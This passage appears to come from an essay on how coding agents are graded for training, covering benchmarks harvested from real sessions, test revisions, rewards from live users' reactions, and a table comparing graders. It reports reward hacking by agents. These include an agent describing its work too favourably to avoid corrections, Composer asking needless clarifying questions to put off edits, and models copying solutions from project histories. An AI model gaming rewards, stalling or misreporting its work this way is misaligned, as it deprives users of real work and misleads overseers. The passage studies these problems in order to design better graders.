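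The benchmark also counts corrections from the simulated user, weighting a hint of doubt at a fifth of an explicit correction. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of attempts and needed 1.38 corrections on average, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% and needed 2.17. Wu, Zhao and colleagues report these counts separately from the score. If a developer included them in a training reward, an agent might learn to discourage complaints, for instance by describing its work too favourably.

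The tasks come from real user sessions, but fewer than 1% of the sessions were kept. The selection favours sessions with clear goals and results that a grader can observe, and the paper acknowledges that this limits its coverage of ambiguous and open-ended work.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* uses a language model to gather the requirements from a whole piece of work, which may span several sessions, and write one complete task description. In 87.6% of the tasks, some of these requirements come from messages after the first. Another agent writes the tests. To check them, the pipeline creates several broken versions of the reference solution, each violating one requirement, and the tests must reject them all. An agent that hasn't seen the solution then attempts the task, and the test writer revises the tests if they seem to have misjudged the attempt.

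Lu and colleagues measured the effect of these revisions on 30 tasks where the pipeline had changed the tests, again using GPT-6 Astra's verdicts. For attempts by GPT-5.6 Terra, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Tests | Correct attempts rejected | Wrong attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 34 of 50 | 3 of 37 |
| After revision | 17 of 50 | 9 of 37 |

The revised tests accepted 33 correct attempts instead of 16, but also three times as many wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that were correct fell slightly, from 84% to 79%. The revised tests may still be better for training, since agents would be rewarded for about twice as many correct attempts, although a third of all correct attempts still failed.

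Four company engineers who had written some of the original code also reviewed 28 tasks. They accepted every task description they saw but didn't review the tests.

The complete descriptions make the tasks fair but remove the original vagueness. When the description writer saw only the user's first message, its descriptions covered 26% of the requirements in work that spanned several sessions and 49% in work from a single session. With the full record, they covered 75% and 78%. Since each requirement in the final description is linked to the messages that support it, a designer could restore the first message, give the later requirements to a simulated user, and keep the tests. But some of those requirements began as agent suggestions that the user merely approved, so the designer would need to find out which ones the user cared about.

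### Learning from users' reactions

Companies can also skip the reconstruction and train on what users do next. The simplest case is code completion, where a model suggests code while the programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes using accepted and rejected suggestions to train a model that handles more than 400 million requests a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives an exact rule for a similar open-source system. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab within ten seconds, before doing anything else, and as rejected otherwise. This reward needs no separate grader, but it counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer takes 11 seconds to decide, and as accepted even if the programmer later deletes it.

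Cursor applied the idea to its coding agent, Composer, and reported the results in March 2026. It collects users' reactions, trains on them, tests the new version and can release it about five hours later. In comparisons between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies became 3.13% less common. Unlike results from the simulated tasks, these come from people doing real work.

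The signal is weak, however, and Cursor says it needs large batches to make progress. If 70% of edits normally stayed in the code, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise that to about 71.6%. A comparison would need roughly 13,000 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level. A user's reaction can also reflect mood, haste or a change of plan. Satisfaction doesn't guarantee correct work either. In the τ-bench study, people's opinions hardly differed between conversations that passed the database check and those that failed it.

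Rewards based on users' reactions can also encourage the wrong kind of question. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, Composer learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions. This presumably worked because users can't reject an edit that hasn't been made. Fixed tests with nobody to answer discourage all questions, whereas this reward encouraged some useless ones. A developer could factor the time users spend answering into the reward, or wait for the result of the whole job before giving one, but waiting would make it harder to tell which actions led to the result.

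Only a company with many users can do live training, and the agent's mistakes affect those users. It's better suited to making edits that people can easily undo than to making payments or deleting files.

### Shortcuts that only training reveals

Any of these graders can reward something other than good work, and designers often don't know how until they train an agent. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly on tasks where the agent had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a project, with the project's existing tests as the reward. Cursor reports that creating such tasks on a large scale led to unexpected reward hacking. Benchmarks have the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects'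 histories.

Brown recommends testing an environment with short training runs before using it at scale, so that designers can look at how the agent's behaviour changes, not just at its score. He says model judges often recognise a shortcut once they see it, but that doesn't prevent the agent from finding it. Xiaomi uses an agent to search for weaknesses, repairs them and repeats the search until the agent finds no more. During training, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, though that figure excludes any cheating the audits missed.

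Vague requests make it harder to say what counts as cheating. Xiaomi treats looking up a published fix as a violation because the task is meant to teach the agent to repair the code itself, but a developer who just wants the bug gone might be happy with the published fix. Xiaomi therefore tells its agents not to retrieve existing solutions, an instruction few real users would think to give.

### Comparing the graders

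The ratings in this table are the author's assessment based on the evidence above, not measurements. "Reliability" means how often the score would match a careful judgement of the work, and "closeness" means how much the agent's task resembles a real request.

| Grader | Reliability | Closeness to real requests | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited tests with a complete description | High | Low | The agent can read every requirement |
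| The same tests with part of the description hidden | Fairly high | Medium | A simulated user has to give consistent answers |
| Tests written for employees' requests, then aligned with them | Medium to high | Medium | Alignment can remove unstated requirements |
| Yes-or-no rubric checked by programs and models | Medium | Medium to high | It suits open-ended work but misses unlisted faults |
| Several accepted results | High if the designer can list them | Medium | It suits choices the user doesn't mind |
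| One suspected error, checked by a validator | High for facts, low for wishes | Low so far | No validator knows an unstated preference |
| Behavioural goals from a recorded session | Medium | High | Real openings, but a selective sample |
| Tests harvested from a whole piece of work | Medium | Medium | Real work, but a complete description |
| Reactions of live users | Low for one reaction, higher for many | Very high | Real users, but a noisy signal that agents can exploit |
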